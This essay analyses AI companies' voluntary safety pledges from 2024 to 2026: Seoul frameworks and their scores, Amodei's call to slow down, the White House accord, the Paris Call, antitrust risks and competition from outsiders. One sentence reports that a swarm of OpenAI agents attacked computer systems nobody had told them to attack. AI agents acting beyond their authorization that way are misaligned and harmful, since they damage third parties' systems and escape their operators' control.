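At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that September. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

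Six signers had not published a framework: Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

This is probably the best evidence that a joint pledge changed what AI companies did. The promise was specific and had a deadline, and anyone could see who had missed it. But companies that were willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign, and new laws were starting to encourage or require frameworks. Companies can use one to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. California requires large frontier developers to publish one, whether or not they have signed a pledge, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

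The frameworks themselves scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues rated them on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Company | White House commitments: tests passed | Seoul framework: score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
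| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for Seoul) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different criteria, so a lower number on the right does not mean a company got worse. The framework scores also do not measure conduct. For example, Elon Musk's xAI, which scored 16%, had committed in its framework to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

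Some companies have also weakened their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Like Anthropic's competitor clause, this provision is written evidence that rivals' conduct can loosen a signer's standards, though it does not show that any particular outsider caused the change.

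Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against each other could lower their standards together. If two companies took turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the other's latest, the risk would be about 60% higher after five releases, although each step would look small.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

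Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet work coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now worried that AI was speeding up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

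Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Hassabis added that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) summarizes the three steps of Amodei's plan. First, frontier developers would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and finally governments would coordinate worldwide.

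Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company needed an agreement to do this. For the next step, Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.

For governments he described four possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* gives them as follows:

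- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four measures for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

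- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Amodei sounded less satisfied than Trump, saying that how to address the risks "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

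The 308-word accord is also less specific than the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues had already found too vague. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the earlier guidelines on tests and transparency reports. In the same article, David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

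Most of the six signers' own frameworks did not clearly describe all four of the accord's measures, although the newsletter AI Central argues that the accord changed nothing because every signer already had them. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues read, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia did not mention internal audit of AI risks, and only OpenAI clearly described a board committee to oversee those risks. The companies may do more than they write down.

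It is hard to tell whether they are adding it. When the Associated Press asked in October, OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, which Altman had promised more than two weeks before the accord. Meta pointed to changes in how its board oversees the company. Nvidia and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, did not reply, and the White House did not directly answer a question about how it would monitor compliance.

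The day before tech leaders signed the accord, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model, which had failed internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). This was the clearest act of restraint that week, and it did not depend on the accord.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

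The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings about serious incidents, and ways to shut down systems that go wrong. The signers also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* explains that this would let people compare models, which is difficult while each company describes danger in its own way. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions.

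The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, which remains open to new signers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the call can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

Shutting down a dangerous system is also harder for some signers than for others. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face distributes other developers' models, so neither can switch off the copies that people have already downloaded.

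### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever reasons the companies give. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a legal analysis, explains that a joint refusal to make a certain product usually falls into this group. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

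The analysis suggests that a safety code might get this gentler treatment if it was adopted by a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association, had no direct effect on prices or output, and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge whether a product is safe. The analysis claims only that lawyers could then make a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, not that the code would be upheld under it.

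By this reasoning, courts are more likely to accept a shared method of testing models than a shared limit on the speed of development, which restricts output almost by definition. Amodei wanted the companies to agree on both.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They say the companies agreed on the day of Amodei's essay to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

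The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). They will have difficulty showing that the companies made an agreement, because the public only saw several executives endorse the same opinion, as Musk did with "Dario is right."

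Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He did not think officials needed to take part in the talks. The wartime waiver for American penicillin makers is a precedent.

Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. He is right about much of that work, because a company can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay a model on its own. But it takes a much greater legal risk if it agrees with its rivals on how long they will all delay their models.

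Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes the waiver. He argues that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules for such an important technology while protected from antitrust law. A waiver also looks politically difficult. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, has called the companies' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

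Because Trump signed the accord, his officials may find it awkward to object to the meetings on safety standards the companies agreed to hold. But the accord does not change the law, and private customers can still sue.

### Who stands outside each pledge

The table shows where some of the main developers stood when each pledge began or, for the first two, after later companies had joined.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
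|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| Microsoft, Cohere | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed, no framework by the end of 2025 | No | Signed |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | No | Signed, no framework by the end of 2025 | No | No |
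| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Chinese companies were never likely to sign a pledge to an American president, so the summits in Seoul and Paris were the real opportunities to include them. Three signed in Seoul but had not published the frameworks they promised. Although they count as participants, a rival deciding how careful to be learned little more about their safeguards than about those of DeepSeek, which did not sign.

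The missing companies matter because several of them make leading open-weight models. Moonshot AI, for example, signed none of the four pledges. People can use these companies' models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic has promised about its own.

Small American developers are also outside some of these arrangements, and not always by choice. In August the White House and the largest companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review the companies' frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. These outsiders seem to want the benefits of membership, unlike a company that stays out to race.

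### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to outsiders

The usual argument against a slowdown is that outsiders, especially Chinese companies, will take whatever lead the signers give up. The Trump administration favours light regulation partly because it wants American AI to stay ahead of China's. Amodei answers that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

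But those treaties limited both sides. Amodei made the comparison while describing a speed limit that the United States and its adversaries would share, so it does not answer the objection that American companies might slow down alone.

How much the signers would lose by slowing down depends on the size of their lead and of the slowdown. Suppose they are six months ahead of the best outsider, about the gap Thorbecke gave between the best closed models and open ones. If they cut their speed by 10% for a year, they lose a little over a month of progress and keep most of their lead. Amodei's claim is reasonable for a slowdown of that size, even if nobody else joins.

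He has also said that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk. The signers could not gain that much time by themselves. Suppose they would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and the outsider in 30. If they slow down to arrive in 36 months, the outsider, which made no pledge, gets there first, and the world gains six months instead of twelve.

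The outsider might take longer than that if it depends on the leaders' ideas, as the follower does in Gan's two-country model. It is uncertain how much Chinese developers depend on those ideas, so a policy that relies on that dependence would be risky.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that the necessary coordination between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests that governments should make AI companies more responsible for the risks they create, and should restrict the electricity and water available to data centres. Such rules would apply to every company in a country, whether or not it had signed a pledge, but not to developers abroad.

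Altman accepts that safety measures slow progress, and thinks they are worth the delay. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Unlike Amodei's argument, this one would apply even if the signers lost their lead.

### Whether the pledges protect the companies that sign them

Other critics say that the signers want to keep outsiders from catching up. The Washington Examiner charges in the full title of *Anthropic Armageddon* that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". According to AI Central, that could happen if Congress turned the accord's measures into law, which the accord leaves open. The six companies would have drafted the rules and would already comply with them, while smaller developers and open-weight publishers would have to pay for new teams, auditors and committees.

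These costs are a bigger burden for a small company. If they came to $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

Fortune (2026) reports that in August Amodei answered critics of AI regulation by saying that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down. The magazine adds that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. That only partly answers the critics, since an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear. A better answer is that lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did when it limited its framework requirement to large ones.

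The charge of protecting incumbents also applies more to a future law than to the pledges. A voluntary pledge doesn't burden outsiders, and it helps them catch up if the signers actually slow down. Safety rules could shield the signers from competition only if a law imposed those rules on their competitors too.

AI Central finds it suspicious that the companies spent September demanding binding federal oversight and then signed a much weaker accord. Perhaps they never wanted the oversight. But Trump had publicly rejected new regulation, so a weak accord may have been all they could get from him.

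Gomez did not object to every joint pledge. Six weeks after the accord, Cohere signed the Paris Call with six governments and several other developers outside the small American group he had criticized.
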